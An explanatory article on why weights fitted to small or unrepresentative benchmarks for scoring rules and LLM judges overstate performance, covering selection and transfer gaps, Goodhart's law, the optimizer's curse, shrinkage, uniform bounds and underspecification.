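# How fitting a scoring rule's weights to a narrow benchmark goes wrong, and what guards against it

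## Weights, a search and a small benchmark

A judgement function is a rule that turns several measurements of an item into one score or verdict. Banks use such rules to grade loan applicants, and software teams use them to decide which of a program's outputs to show a customer. Each measurement is called a signal, and its weight is the number that sets how much it counts. When a language model reads the item and gives the verdict, engineers call the model a judge, and its written instructions largely determine how much each signal counts.

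The simplest judgement function is a weighted average. If an item $x$ has signals $s_1(x)$ to $s_k(x)$ and the weights are $w_1$ to $w_k$, its score is

$$J_w(x)=\frac{w_1 s_1(x)+\dots+w_k s_k(x)}{w_1+\dots+w_k}.$$

A designer can set the weights by feel or count every signal alike (equal weights). A designer who has some examples with trusted labels can also run a weight search, in which a computer tries many settings, called candidates, and keeps the one whose scores agree best with the labels. The labelled examples form the benchmark sample. The target distribution is the full range of cases, in their real proportions, on which the judgement function will have to work. The search tests candidates only on the benchmark sample, so a high score there is only indirect evidence of how well the function will work on the target distribution.

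### A calibrator for video

In *The Reward Calibrator That Learns the Shape of Its Own Judgment*, Romitelli (2026) describes one such search in enough detail to follow step by step. Romitelli, a developer, was writing in April 2026 about his own system, a pipeline that produces video and scores each clip from 0 to 1 on five signals. One is visual drift, which measures how closely a clip stays to its source frame. The others are colour harmony, motion continuity, composition stability and narrative coherence, the last of which is supplied by a language model. When a signal is missing for a clip, the calibrator leaves it out of both the sum and the divisor, so that it doesn't count as a zero.

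The search runs in two stages. It first tries five values for each of the five weights, which makes $5^5 = 3{,}125$ candidates. It then takes the best of these and performs coordinate descent: it nudges one weight at a time, in steps of 0.02, and stops when no nudge improves the result. The quantity it tries to raise is

$$0.7 \times \text{accuracy} + 0.3 \times r,$$

where accuracy is most naturally the rate at which the score agrees with the logged decision to accept or reject a clip, and $r$ is the Pearson correlation between the score and a logged quality rating. Each raw weight must lie between 0.05 and 0.50. The calibrator sets aside 20% of the examples as a held-out set, meaning examples that play no part in choosing the weights, and with fewer than ten examples it does not search at all but keeps its default weights.

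Romitelli wants the bounds to stop any one signal from dominating the rest, but a raw weight of 0.50 against four weights of 0.05 still gives one signal 71% of the score. The ten-example minimum is also low. With ten examples, the search uses eight clips and the other two are held out. Accuracy on eight clips can take only nine values, so many of the thousands of candidates will tie.

Romitelli warns that if the benchmark data is narrow, "the search can still find a polished lie". He reports no example of this because he put off the formal search. The weights in production (0.30 for visual drift, 0.25 for colour harmony and 0.15 for each of the others) come from a baseline run in February 2026. The calibrator is therefore good evidence of how people build these tools, but not of how they turn out.

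Romitelli reports that on the 69 rendered jobs in the February run, narrative coherence accounted for 65.2% of the flags that sent work to a human reviewer and motion continuity for another 17.4%, while visual drift, which has the largest weight, flagged nothing. He concludes that the largest weight is on a signal that doesn't discriminate between jobs. That may be right, but it is also possible that none of the 69 jobs drifted, in which case a search on them could take weight away from the signal that would catch drift later. We can't tell which from the flags. We couldn't tell from the correlation term either, although Romitelli expects it to penalise weights that let a flat signal dominate. Pearson correlation ignores added constants and changes of scale, so if no values are missing, a signal that is the same for every clip can carry any weight without changing $r$. The term instead penalises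 heavy weight on a signal that varies independently of quality.

### How small the benchmarks are

People have to label these examples by hand, so there are seldom many. Google's guide for web developers, *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)*, recommends 30 to 50 labelled pairs of input and output. The developer runs the judge on them, reads its mistakes, rewrites its instructions and repeats until the judge agrees with the human labels often enough, for example 85% of the time. This is a weight search done by hand, with each rewritten set of instructions as a candidate. The developer then runs a final test on 20 fresh examples.

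Other suppliers suggest similar numbers of examples. In its documentation for tuning judges on the data platform Databricks, Microsoft asks for at least 10 traces (records of a program's runs) and says that 50 to 100 give better results. *AlignEval*, an app for building judges, opens its evaluation mode after 20 labels, though its developer thinks that is too few and suggests 50 to 100. In its follow-up guide, *Build an expert judge*, Google prefers 30 labels from a domain expert to 300 from non-experts. Better labels help, but the result still depends on which 30 examples the developer happened to pick.

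That luck is considerable with 30 examples, because each label changes the score by 3.3 percentage points. A judge that would agree with people on 80% of all such cases should miss the 85% target. But by a binomial calculation, it has about a one in four chance of getting 26 or more of the 30 right, and so meeting the target, on the first version of the instructions alone. Google likewise warns developers that a good first score may be "a coincidence driven by a few easy cases".

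The guide suggests a mix of 10 passes and 20 failures, because a judge that acts as a gatekeeper has to be good at spotting bad outputs. This mix is sensible for improving the judge's instructions, but it isn't meant to match the proportions in real traffic, so agreement on this set may differ from agreement in use.

### Two causes and two gaps

Luck and a lopsided mix are separate troubles, and they need separate names.

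Chance fit is agreement with a benchmark that comes only from which cases the benchmark happens to contain. Suppose a football supporter looks for what his team's wins have in common across eight home matches. He tries the weekday, the kick-off time, the colour of the visitors' shirts and the weather, and finds that the team won whenever it rained. The pattern holds only because of which eight matches he looked at, and it would most likely disappear over another thirty.

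Now suppose a driver compares four sets of tyres through a dry July and ranks them correctly for dry roads. Another thousand kilometres in the same weather would make that ranking more reliable, but he would still learn nothing about how the tyres perform on ice. His trials are an unrepresentative sample because they come from a different mix of cases than the target distribution, and adding more trials of the same kind does not fix that.

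Either could happen to the video calibrator. The accepted clips in a short log might happen to have harmonious colours, and the search would then give weight to colour for no good reason. Or the log might consist mostly of landscapes when the users mostly want dialogue. Romitelli's record format has an optional field for scene type, so a developer could check the mix, but the search he describes doesn't use that field.

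Each cause has its own measure. Write $\hat w$ for the winning candidate, and compare three scores for it: $A_{\text{bench}}$ on the examples used to choose it, $A_{\text{new}}$ on new examples from the same source, and $A_{\text{target}}$ on the target distribution. Then

$$\text{selection gap} = A_{\text{bench}}(\hat w) - A_{\text{new}}(\hat w),$$

$$\text{transfer gap} = A_{\text{new}}(\hat w) - A_{\text{target}}(\hat w).$$

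The two gaps add up to the difference between the winner's benchmark score and its score in actual use. For example, a winner might agree with 92% of the benchmark labels, 84% of labels on new examples from the same source, and 70% in actual use. Its selection gap would be 8 points and its transfer gap 14. A much larger benchmark from the same source would shrink the selection gap but leave the transfer gap roughly unchanged. The selection gap tends to grow as the search tries more candidates. The transfer gap depends on how the benchmark's cases differ from the real ones, and can be negative if the real ones are easier.

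Romitelli's held-out set comes from the same log as the rest of his examples, so it can expose the selection gap, if the set is large enough, but not the transfer gap. He also runs a check he calls the control, which compares the best score from the grid with the score after coordinate descent to see whether the refinement helped. Both scores appear to come from the examples that the search itself used. An improvement therefore shows that coordinate descent fit those examples better, but the entire improvement may be due to chance.

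Labels can also differ from what people actually want, and neither gap measures this. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of labellers choosing an option that only appears to match their intent. The calibrator could have a similar problem. Its quality ratings may come from an automated assessment, and its accept-or-reject labels are the pipeline's earlier decisions. If the old weights helped to make those decisions, the search will favour candidates that behave like the old weights. The scores could then be poor even if both gaps were zero.

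### Goodhart's law

Writers on artificial intelligence often discuss failures like these under the name Goodhart's law. In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. The usual wording today is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguished four mechanisms. They use "goal" for what one wants and "proxy" for what one measures in its place.

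- *Regressional*: the proxy is the goal plus noise, so whoever selects for a high proxy also selects for lucky noise.
- *Extremal*: selection leads into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- *Causal*: somebody acts to raise the proxy, and the action itself breaks the link to the goal.
- *Adversarial*: another party, with goals of its own, exploits the proxy.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives everyday examples of two of them. Drafting basketball players by height alone is regressional, since height is only loosely correlated with ability. Carrying an umbrella to make it rain is causal.

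The regressional variant describes the weight search exactly and is the same thing as chance fit. A candidate's benchmark score is its true performance plus noise from the sample, and the search picks the highest sum. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no choice of measure avoids this as long as the measure is inexact. The regressional variant is also the mildest of the four. Gao and colleagues show that if the goal and the noise are independent and normally distributed, the expected goal keeps rising with the proxy. In that case the top-scoring candidate is still the best choice, but its score overstates its true performance.

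An unrepresentative benchmark looks more like the extremal variant, but the match is imperfect. Manheim and Garrabrant include relations learned from too few observations or with too simple a model, and they mention "out of sample prediction" as a form of the problem. But in their account, selection causes the failure by moving into unfamiliar conditions. An unrepresentative benchmark differs from the conditions of intended use from the start, so even weights that nobody had optimised could show a transfer gap.

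The extremal variant proper arises later, when the finished judgement function is used to choose among items. Gao and colleagues studied that stage by letting a large judge stand in for human opinion, training smaller judges on its verdicts, and then selecting answers that a small judge scored highly. As they selected harder, the large judge's score for the chosen answers first rose and then fell. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal effects and use length as an illustration. If longer answers are better throughout the training examples, the judge learns that longer is better, and hard selection then finds answers so long that the rule no longer holds. Romitelli's pipeline also picks clips by their score, so it could have this problem even with weights that had been properly fitted to the log.

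The causal and adversarial variants have little to do with the search. Trying candidate weights on recorded clips changes neither the clips nor their labels. A causal failure would need someone to act on a signal, for example by tinting every clip to raise its colour harmony. (Gao and colleagues use "causal" more loosely, applying it to selecting on a feature that does not cause quality, which Manheim and Garrabrant would count as regressional or extremal.) An adversarial failure needs an opponent. Fitting five weights does not involve one, but a supplier of clips who learned the formula could become one.

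Gao and colleagues also remark that overfitting, which means fitting the chance features of a sample, is a special case of Goodhart's law. The proxy is the score on a finite set of examples, and the goal is performance on other examples too. Early in a search both improve, because the sample resembles those other examples. Once the search has fitted what they have in common, only the benchmark score keeps rising. This explains chance fit but not the problem of an unrepresentative sample, where the proxy would be wrong even with unlimited examples.

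Calling the problem Goodhart's law rather than overfitting raises the question of harm. Overfitting ordinarily means that the benchmark score has risen more than real performance, but the term doesn't specify whether real performance has stalled or dropped. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, under which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it does damage. They prove that the outcome depends on how often very large discrepancies between measure and goal occur, with long tails favouring the strong law. Goodhart's law also covers bad labels and bad mixes, which "overfitting" tends to leave out.

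The term does not specify the size of either gap or which of the two is to blame. Manheim and Garrabrant note that people have used it so broadly that it may have become ambiguous. Demski and Garrabrant observe that most people who hear it think of the adversarial kind, in which somebody manipulates the measure. That is a poor guide to a grid search over eight labelled clips, because the search can go wrong without any manipulation.

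## The mathematics of choosing the best-scoring weights

Even when a benchmark is fair, the winner of a search will usually do better on the benchmark than in use. If every benchmark item is an independent random draw from the target distribution, the transfer gap is zero and the selection gap accounts for the whole difference.

Let $a_i$ be the true accuracy of candidate $i$, meaning the share of all target cases that it would judge correctly, and let $\hat a_i$ be its accuracy on the $n$ benchmark items. Over repeated samples $\hat a_i$ averages out at $a_i$, with a standard deviation of

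$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{a_i(1-a_i)}{n}}.$$

For a true accuracy of 0.70 and 50 items, $\sigma$ is about 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points. A candidate with this accuracy scores 80% or better on about 8% of samples, so a developer who tests it alone will seldom be badly misled. With 20 unrelated candidates, all 70% accurate, the chance that at least one reaches 80% is about 81%, and the search will keep the highest scorer.

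### The optimizer's curse

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 article. It is closely related to the winner's curse in auctions. If each bidder's estimate of an item's worth is right on average, the highest bidder has probably overestimated it.

The proof is short, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets it out. Let $w$ be the winner on the benchmark and $m$ the candidate that is truly best. Then

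$$\hat a_w-a_w\;\ge\;\hat a_w-a_m\;\ge\;\hat a_m-a_m.$$

The left-hand inequality holds because $m$ is at least as accurate as $w$, and the right-hand one because $w$ scored at least as high as $m$. Nobody picked $m$ for its score, so its error $\hat a_m-a_m$ averages zero over repeated samples, and the winner's error must therefore average zero or more. The blog post *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) adds that the winner's average error is zero only if the search is certain to find the truly best candidate.

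The middle term shows that, on average, the winning score is at least as high as the true accuracy of the best candidate on the list. A benchmark score of 85% may therefore be higher than any candidate could achieve in use. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same bias from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages. This argument doesn't need a finite list, so it also covers a search that adjusts weights continuously.

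### How the excess grows

The best of $N$ scores is below a value $v$ only if all $N$ scores are. If the candidates are independent and each scores below $v$ with probability $F(v)$, the best score is below $v$ with probability $F(v)^N$. This probability shrinks as $N$ grows, so the expected best score rises.

A simple formula limits how fast. Write $\varepsilon_i=\hat a_i-a_i$ for the error in each score, and treat the errors as normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. For any positive number $t$,

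$$e^{t\,E[\max \varepsilon_i]}\;\le\;E\!\left[e^{t\max \varepsilon_i}\right]\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}E\!\left[e^{t\varepsilon_i}\right]=N e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives $E[\max\varepsilon_i]\le \ln N/t+t\sigma^2/2$. The right-hand side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2\ln N}/\sigma$, where it equals

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}.$$

For independent candidates, the true figure slowly approaches this limit as $N$ grows. The table compares the formula with the exact values for normal errors. It also shows the expected best score when every candidate has a true accuracy of 70% and is tested on 50 items. Ben-Haim reprints the exact values for 3 and 10 candidates from the 2006 article.

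| Independent candidates | Expected excess, in units of σ | √(2 ln N) | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.45 | 0.82 |
| 3,125 | 3.55 | 4.01 | 0.93 |

The last entry is slightly too high because accuracy cannot exceed 1, which makes high scores rarer than the normal curve implies. An exact binomial calculation gives 0.91. For 20 candidates the two methods agree at 0.82. Going from 20 candidates to 3,125 makes the search 156 times larger but doesn't quite double the excess, so most of the excess comes from the first 20 candidates.

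### Similar weights share their luck

The grid in Romitelli's video calibrator has 3,125 settings, but they are far from independent. If it uses the same five values for every weight, five of the settings weight everything equally and define the same judgement function, because the score divides by the sum of the weights. Eight clips also allow only $2^8=256$ patterns of acceptance and rejection, so many settings must accept and reject exactly the same clips.

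Settings that are merely close to each other also tend to be right and wrong on the same items. Suppose two rules are each 70% accurate and give different verdicts on a share $d$ of cases. The correlation between their benchmark scores is then

$$\rho = 1-\frac{d}{2\times0.70\times0.30}.$$

If two candidates disagree on about 4% of cases, or two items in 50, their correlation $\rho$ is 0.9. If every pair of candidates has this correlation, each candidate's error is the sum of a part that all of them share and a part of its own. The shared part raises or lowers every score together, so it doesn't affect which candidate wins, and it averages zero over repeated samples. Only the separate parts produce an excess, and their standard deviation is $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$. At $\rho=0.9$ this cuts the expected excess for 3,125 candidates from 23 points to about 7. Fewer than five independent candidates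 would produce the same excess.

A real grid falls between these cases. Neighbouring settings may disagree on very few items, while a setting that puts most of the weight on colour and one that puts most of it on narrative may disagree on many. The number of settings alone is therefore a poor predictor of the size of the selection gap.

The curse also affects searches that explicitly test only a few settings. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry on an explanatory website about mathematics and AI alignment, points out that a search that follows a gradient uphill without listing its options still selects from a large space and still follows upward errors.

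### An inflated score and a bad choice

If all 20 candidates are exactly 70% accurate, the winning score is badly inflated, but the choice does no harm because any other candidate would have done as well. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on selecting the best option in randomised experiments, treats avoiding an inflated score and avoiding a poor choice as separate objectives, and finds that the best correction depends on which of them matters to the decision-maker.

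When rules differ in true accuracy, the winner's score is less inflated and there is a better rule for the search to find. The 2006 article illustrated this with three options whose true values were equally spaced, and Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in its table. With a spacing of one $\sigma$, the winner's estimate exceeds its true value by 0.54$\sigma$ on average (the original table had 0.22$\sigma$), and the best option wins 73% of the time. At two $\sigma$, the excess is 0.21$\sigma$ and the best option wins 92% of the time. On a 50-item benchmark, one $\sigma$ is about 6.5 points, so three rules would have to be spaced that far apart for the search to pick the best one about three times in four.

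Candidate weights often differ by less. Suppose their true accuracies are normally distributed around a mean $\mu$ with standard deviation $\tau$, and that each benchmark score adds independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The covariance between true accuracy and score is then $\tau^2$, and the variance of the scores is $\tau^2+\sigma^2$. The best prediction of a candidate's true accuracy from its score is the regression line

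$$E[a_i\mid \hat a_i]=\mu+b(\hat a_i-\mu),\qquad b=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}.$$

The factor $b$ is the fraction of a candidate's lead over the average that is likely to be real. The formula moves every score towards the average, and moves it further when there is more noise. This is called shrinkage.

With 20 candidates, $\mu=0.70$, $\tau=0.03$ and $\sigma=0.065$, the scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.03^2+0.065^2}\approx0.072$, so the best score should be about $1.87\times0.072$, or 13 points, above average. But $b$ is only about 0.18, so the winner's true accuracy should be only about 2.4 points above average. The developer therefore sees a score of about 83% for a candidate whose true accuracy is about 72.4%, an inflation of 11 points. The most accurate of the 20 would have an accuracy of about 75.6%, so choosing the wrong candidate loses about 3 points. The search was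 still worth running, because a candidate picked at random would be 70% accurate on average.

Ten times as many items would help with both. With 500 items, $b$ rises to 0.68, the winner scores about 7 points above average, and 4.6 of those points are real.

The same formula works for the winner and for a candidate picked at random because the search chooses the winner using only the scores. Once the formula has taken the scores into account, knowing which candidate won adds no information about true accuracy. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) confirms this with 10,000 simulated experiments, keeping only those with statistically significant results. The unadjusted estimates were too high on average, but the shrunken ones were not, whatever the selection threshold.

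That simulation used the correct values of $\mu$ and $\tau$, which a developer has to estimate. *SAGE* (2026), which describes a system that searches for better prompts, estimates them from its results and shrinks the measured gain of each winning prompt. The noise there exceeded the true spread, as in the example above, and the corrections were substantial. Poor estimates of $\mu$ and $\tau$ will leave some bias. Arbital makes the stronger objection that a very wide search will tend to find any flaws in the correction's assumptions.

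Shrinkage also does little to improve the choice of weights in a typical search. All the candidates are scored on the same items, so their scores are about equally noisy, and pulling them all towards the average by the same fraction leaves their order unchanged. The order can change when some scores are much noisier than others. In an example from Arbital, five actions are worth \$10 each, with estimates that have a standard deviation of \$2, and five are worth −\$20 each, with a standard deviation of \$100. Picking the highest estimate selects a losing action about nine times out of ten. A developer runs a milder form of this risk by testing some versions of a judge's instructions on 50 examples and others on only five.

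### A guarantee for every candidate at once

The calculations so far give averages, and they rest on assumptions about how the true accuracies vary. Another approach asks for a margin of error that holds for all the candidates together, whatever their true accuracies are. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of $n$ independent values between 0 and 1 can stray from its mean. For one candidate,

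$$P\left(|\hat a_i-a_i|\ge\epsilon\right)\le 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}.$$

The chance that at least one of $N$ candidates is off by $\epsilon$ is at most the sum of the separate chances, $2Ne^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. Setting this sum equal to a small probability $\delta$ and solving for $\epsilon$ gives the uniform bound

$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 3,125 candidates, 100 items and $\delta=0.05$, $\epsilon$ is about 0.24, so in 95% of samples no candidate's score is more than 24 points from its true accuracy. For a single candidate, the same formula gives 14 points. Reducing the margin for 3,125 candidates to 5 points would take about 2,350 items.

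The bound also limits the damage from a bad choice, because if every score is within $\epsilon$ of the truth, the winner's true accuracy is within $2\epsilon$ of the best available. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) uses a result of this kind to choose how to combine the verdicts of up to seven language-model judges. The extra error from picking among $N$ fitted combinations grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln N/n}$, where $n$ is the number of labels set aside for the choice. The paper compares a menu of 21 combinations with one of 42. Doubling the menu raises this term by only about 11%, while halving the number of labels would raise it by 41%.

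For most weight searches, a bound of 24 points is far too high. Even if all 3,125 candidates were independent and 70% accurate, the winner's score on 100 items would exceed its true accuracy by about 16 points on average. With a correlation of 0.9 between candidates, the excess would be about 5 points. The bound is loose because it adds up the candidates' chances of error as if no two ever went wrong together, but neighbouring settings nearly always do. It also assumes the largest variance an accuracy score can have, which occurs at a true accuracy of 50%, and it covers errors in both directions, although only overestimates inflate the winner's score.

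The bound can still be too optimistic if the items are not independent. Suppose the 100 clips come from 20 jobs, five from each, and a judge's successes on clips from the same job have a correlation of 0.5. The 100 clips then give about as much precision as 33 independent ones.

### When further searching does harm

In the example of the 20 candidates, adding more would keep slowly raising the winner's expected true accuracy, because the new candidates are as good as the original 20. By contrast, a search that keeps refining one setting can make the choice worse. Once it runs out of real improvements, it can still raise the benchmark score by moving away from the weights that work best.

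This happened in Cawley and Talbot's experiments, reported in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (2010). Their classifiers had two layers of fitting. An inner calculation set the coefficients, and an outer search set a few controls, such as how strongly the classifier responds to each input. Those controls correspond to the weights of a judgement function. The outer search scored each setting by four-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into four parts, fits the classifier on three of them, and measures its error on the fourth. It does this four times, holding out a different part each time, and averages the errors.

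They drew 1,000 artificial data sets of 64 items each from a known distribution so that they could also calculate the true error. On average, the cross-validation error fell throughout the search, while the true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then rose slowly. In one data set that they plotted separately, the later rise was much larger. The search had overfitted the cross-validation score, which developers often use to prevent overfitting.

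In another simulation, Cawley and Talbot kept the training data fixed and chose the classifier's settings on 100 different validation sets of 64 items each. Averaged over the sets, the validation error was close to the true error at every setting. But the individual sets led to very different choices, and some of the classifiers were far too simple and others far too complex. With 256 items per validation set, the choices clustered much more tightly around the best setting. They conclude that when a score is used to choose settings, it matters at least as much that the score varies little from sample to sample as that it is right on average.

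Their most direct evidence on the number of weights comes from tests on 13 standard data sets, which compared a classifier that has one sensitivity control for all its inputs with a version that has a separate control for each. The multi-control version can reproduce the single-control version exactly, so with perfect tuning it would never do worse. But the single-control version had significantly lower error on most of the data sets, and the multi-control version was significantly better on only one, which had 1,300 training items. On a heart-disease data set with 13 inputs and 170 training items, the single-control version got 16.7% of new cases wrong and the multi-control version 22.8%, even though the multi-control version had scored better on the criterion used for tuning.

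When Cawley and Talbot chose the controls once on all the data and then cross-validated with those controls fixed, they understated the error on all 13 data sets, by between 0.02 and 1.2 percentage points. This inflated scores much less than the 11 points in the worked example above, but the search had only two controls to adjust. The inflation was still often as large as the difference between competing methods. They tested classifiers rather than judges, but the mechanism requires only a search that optimises a score measured on a finite sample, as a weight search does.

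### Candidates that depend on earlier scores

The uniform bound requires the list of candidates to be fixed before anyone sees the data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues observe in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) that statistical theory generally makes this assumption, but in practice analysts reuse data and use earlier results to decide what to try next. Statisticians call this adaptive analysis.

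In an extreme example, a developer tests 101 rules on 100 items with yes-or-no labels. The rules guess at random, so each has a true accuracy of 50%, but the best one has an expected score of about 63%. The developer then reverses every rule that scored below 50% and combines all 101 in a majority vote. Each rule now agrees with the labels slightly more often than not, by chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. It will score about 79% on the same 100 items, although its true accuracy is still 50%.

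The developer ran only 102 tests, but different results in the first 101 would have led to a different last candidate. The bound therefore has to cover all $2^{101}$ possible sets of reversals, and its margin grows to more than 60 points, which is too wide to guarantee anything.

The coordinate descent in Romitelli's calibrator is adaptive too, since each nudge starts from the best setting so far. The bound still holds, because one can count every setting the search might reach. Steps of 0.02 between 0.05 and 0.50 allow about 23 values for each weight from a given starting point, so 3,125 starting points give roughly 20 billion settings. With 100 items, the margin rises from 24 points to 37.

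A developer who rewrites a judge's instructions by hand has no such list. Reading the judge's mistakes also reveals far more about the sample than a single score does, so the developer can fit the next version to the quirks of individual items. Counting the versions tried will therefore understate the risk of overfitting. Adaptive changes don't always overfit, since a developer may find and fix a real fault in the instructions, but the theory no longer guarantees that the new score is accurate.

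Dwork and colleagues also prove that it is possible to accurately answer a number of adaptive questions that grows exponentially with the sample size. This requires giving the analyst something other than the raw sample averages. Practical procedures such as the reusable holdout and the Ladder similarly restrict what each answer reveals.

### Accurate scores for the wrong cases

All of these results concern the distribution the benchmark items came from. They limit the selection gap but not the transfer gap.

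A larger sample can make a transfer gap harder to notice. As the number of items grows, $\sigma$ falls towards zero and the shrinkage factor $b$ rises towards 1. With 100,000 clips from the wrong source and the same spread of true accuracies as before, $b$ would be about 0.998. The correction would then barely change the winner's score, however badly the winner performed on the clips users wanted.

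## The mathematics of an unrepresentative benchmark

Suppose a developer has unlimited labelled items, all drawn from a mix of cases that differs from the one in use. The search then finds the best weights for the benchmark's source, so the selection gap is zero and any shortfall in use is due to the transfer gap.

### A correlation that holds only on the benchmark

For example, a judgement function might combine two signals, each measured relative to its average. Each item has a true quality $c$ with variance 1. The first signal, $x=c+e$, is a noisy reading of that quality, where the noise $e$ also has variance 1 and is unrelated to everything else. The second signal, $p$, measures polish, such as layout and fluent wording, and has variance 1. On the benchmark, polish has a correlation of 0.9 with quality, perhaps because careful professionals wrote the good examples and hurried amateurs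 wrote the bad ones. In the target distribution the correlation is 0, because careless writers there polish their work as often as careful ones.

The score is $J=ax+bp$, and the search chooses $a$ and $b$ to minimise the average squared difference between $J$ and $c$. Setting the derivatives to zero gives one equation for each signal:

$$\operatorname{Var}(x)\,a+\operatorname{Cov}(x,p)\,b=\operatorname{Cov}(x,c),$$

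$$\operatorname{Cov}(x,p)\,a+\operatorname{Var}(p)\,b=\operatorname{Cov}(p,c).$$

On the benchmark these are $2a+0.9b=1$ and $0.9a+b=0.9$, so

$$a=\frac{0.19}{1.19}\approx0.16,\qquad b=\frac{0.90}{1.19}\approx0.76.$$

Polish gets almost five times the weight of the reading. This is correct for the benchmark, where polish correlates more strongly with quality (0.9) than the reading does ($1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$). The combined score has a slightly higher correlation than either, $\sqrt{a+0.9b}\approx0.92$.

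In the target distribution, polish adds only noise. The covariance of $J$ with quality is just $a$, and the variance of $J$ is $2a^2+b^2$, so the correlation falls to

$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{2a^2+b^2}}\approx\frac{0.16}{0.79}\approx0.20.$$

| Rule | Correlation with quality on the benchmark | Correlation in the target distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted weights | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Polish alone | 0.90 | 0.00 |
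| Equal weights, with the reading first rescaled to variance 1 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Noisy reading alone | 0.71 | 0.71 |

If everything is normally distributed, a score whose correlation with quality is $\rho$ orders a random pair of items correctly with probability $\tfrac12+\arcsin(\rho)/\pi$. The fitted score orders 87% of pairs correctly on the benchmark and 56% in use, where chance is 50%. The reading alone orders 75% correctly in both places, but it ranks last on the benchmark.

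A small difference in mix between the benchmark and the target distribution would do no harm. The fitted weights beat the reading alone as long as polish correlates with quality at 0.61 or above in the target distribution. If that correlation is below −0.21, the fitted score tends to rank better items below worse ones.

Noise in the direct signal also contributes to the problem, because the search relies on a stand-in mainly when the direct signal is poor. If $e$ had a variance of 0.1 instead of 1, the best benchmark weights would be 0.66 on the reading and 0.31 on polish, and the fitted score would still correlate at 0.87 with quality in use.

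D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, cite a medical case of the same kind. A classifier for skin lesions relied heavily on the ink surgeons had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. The ink was informative in the training images, but a classifier meant to help with diagnosis would see the lesion before anyone had marked it. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, because the faulty signal gives the best fit and so every well-fitted classifier will rely on it.

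### Weights the benchmark cannot determine

D'Amour and colleagues are more concerned with another failure, which they call underspecification. Many settings of the weights do equally well on data from the benchmark's source, but only some of them also work in the target distribution, and nothing in that data distinguishes them from the rest.

The simplest case is a signal that never varies. Suppose the judge has a signal $h$ that equals 1 for harmful items and 0 for all others, and the benchmark contains no harmful items. The term $w_h h$ is zero for every item, so a weight of 0 and a weight of −10 give identical scores. More items from the same source will not distinguish the two weights. But if one item in twenty is harmful in actual use, a judge with a weight of −10 will reject those items, while a judge with a weight of 0 will score them as if they were harmless.

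The search still returns a number for $w_h$. It may be the starting value, the first of the tied settings on the grid, or zero if the procedure favours small weights. The output does not show whether the data support this number.

A signal stuck at a nonzero value can be more misleading. Suppose every benchmark clip scores 1 for safety, and the judge accepts clips whose weighted average is above a fixed cut-off. Extra weight on safety pulls every clip's weighted average towards 1, which has much the same effect as lowering the cut-off. If accepting more clips improves agreement with the labels, the search will give safety a large weight, even though the benchmark contains no evidence about unsafe clips.

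Weights can also be undetermined when the signals vary but the benchmark determines only a combination of the weights. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a standard epidemic model whose two unknowns are the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average number of days $D$ that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate $\beta-1/D$, so early data determine only that difference. A $\beta$ of 0.2 with a $D$ of 10 gives the same early growth as a $\beta$ of 0.6 with a $D$ of 2. But in the model, about 15% of the population are infected at the peak with the first pair of values, and only about 1.5% with the second. In their simulations, the forecast depended on the value of $D$ from which the fitting procedure started.

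Judgement functions have this problem when two signals are nearly duplicates. Suppose the number of facts in an answer and its length have a correlation of 0.99 on the benchmark, and each has a correlation of 0.80 with quality. A score based on facts alone, on length alone or on their average will have a correlation of 0.80 with quality, to two decimal places. Now suppose that in the target distribution the number of facts predicts quality as well as before, but length is uncorrelated with both. The scores' correlations with quality become 0.80 for facts, 0 for length and 0.57 for the average.

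With unlimited items, the average would win by 0.002. On a real benchmark, which of the three candidates wins is a matter of chance. The winner's score will barely be inflated, because the particular items sampled raise or lower the scores of candidates with almost identical verdicts by almost the same amount. A bad rule can therefore win by chance without producing a selection gap that a held-out set could detect.

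### Tests of underspecification

Geneticists predict traits with weighted sums of genetic variants. Many variants are near-duplicates, so geneticists usually sort them into clusters and use one from each. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 such rules to predict pressure inside the eye, using data from the UK Biobank, a large health study. The rules differed only in which variant represented each cluster. They did about equally well on British participants, and the rule that used the standard method of choosing variants did slightly better than most. On participants whom the study classed as non-British, performance varied far more, and the standard rule did no better than the others. The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was only 0.135. A low correlation is expected when the British scores are so close together, but it still made those scores almost useless for choosing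 a rule to use on other populations.

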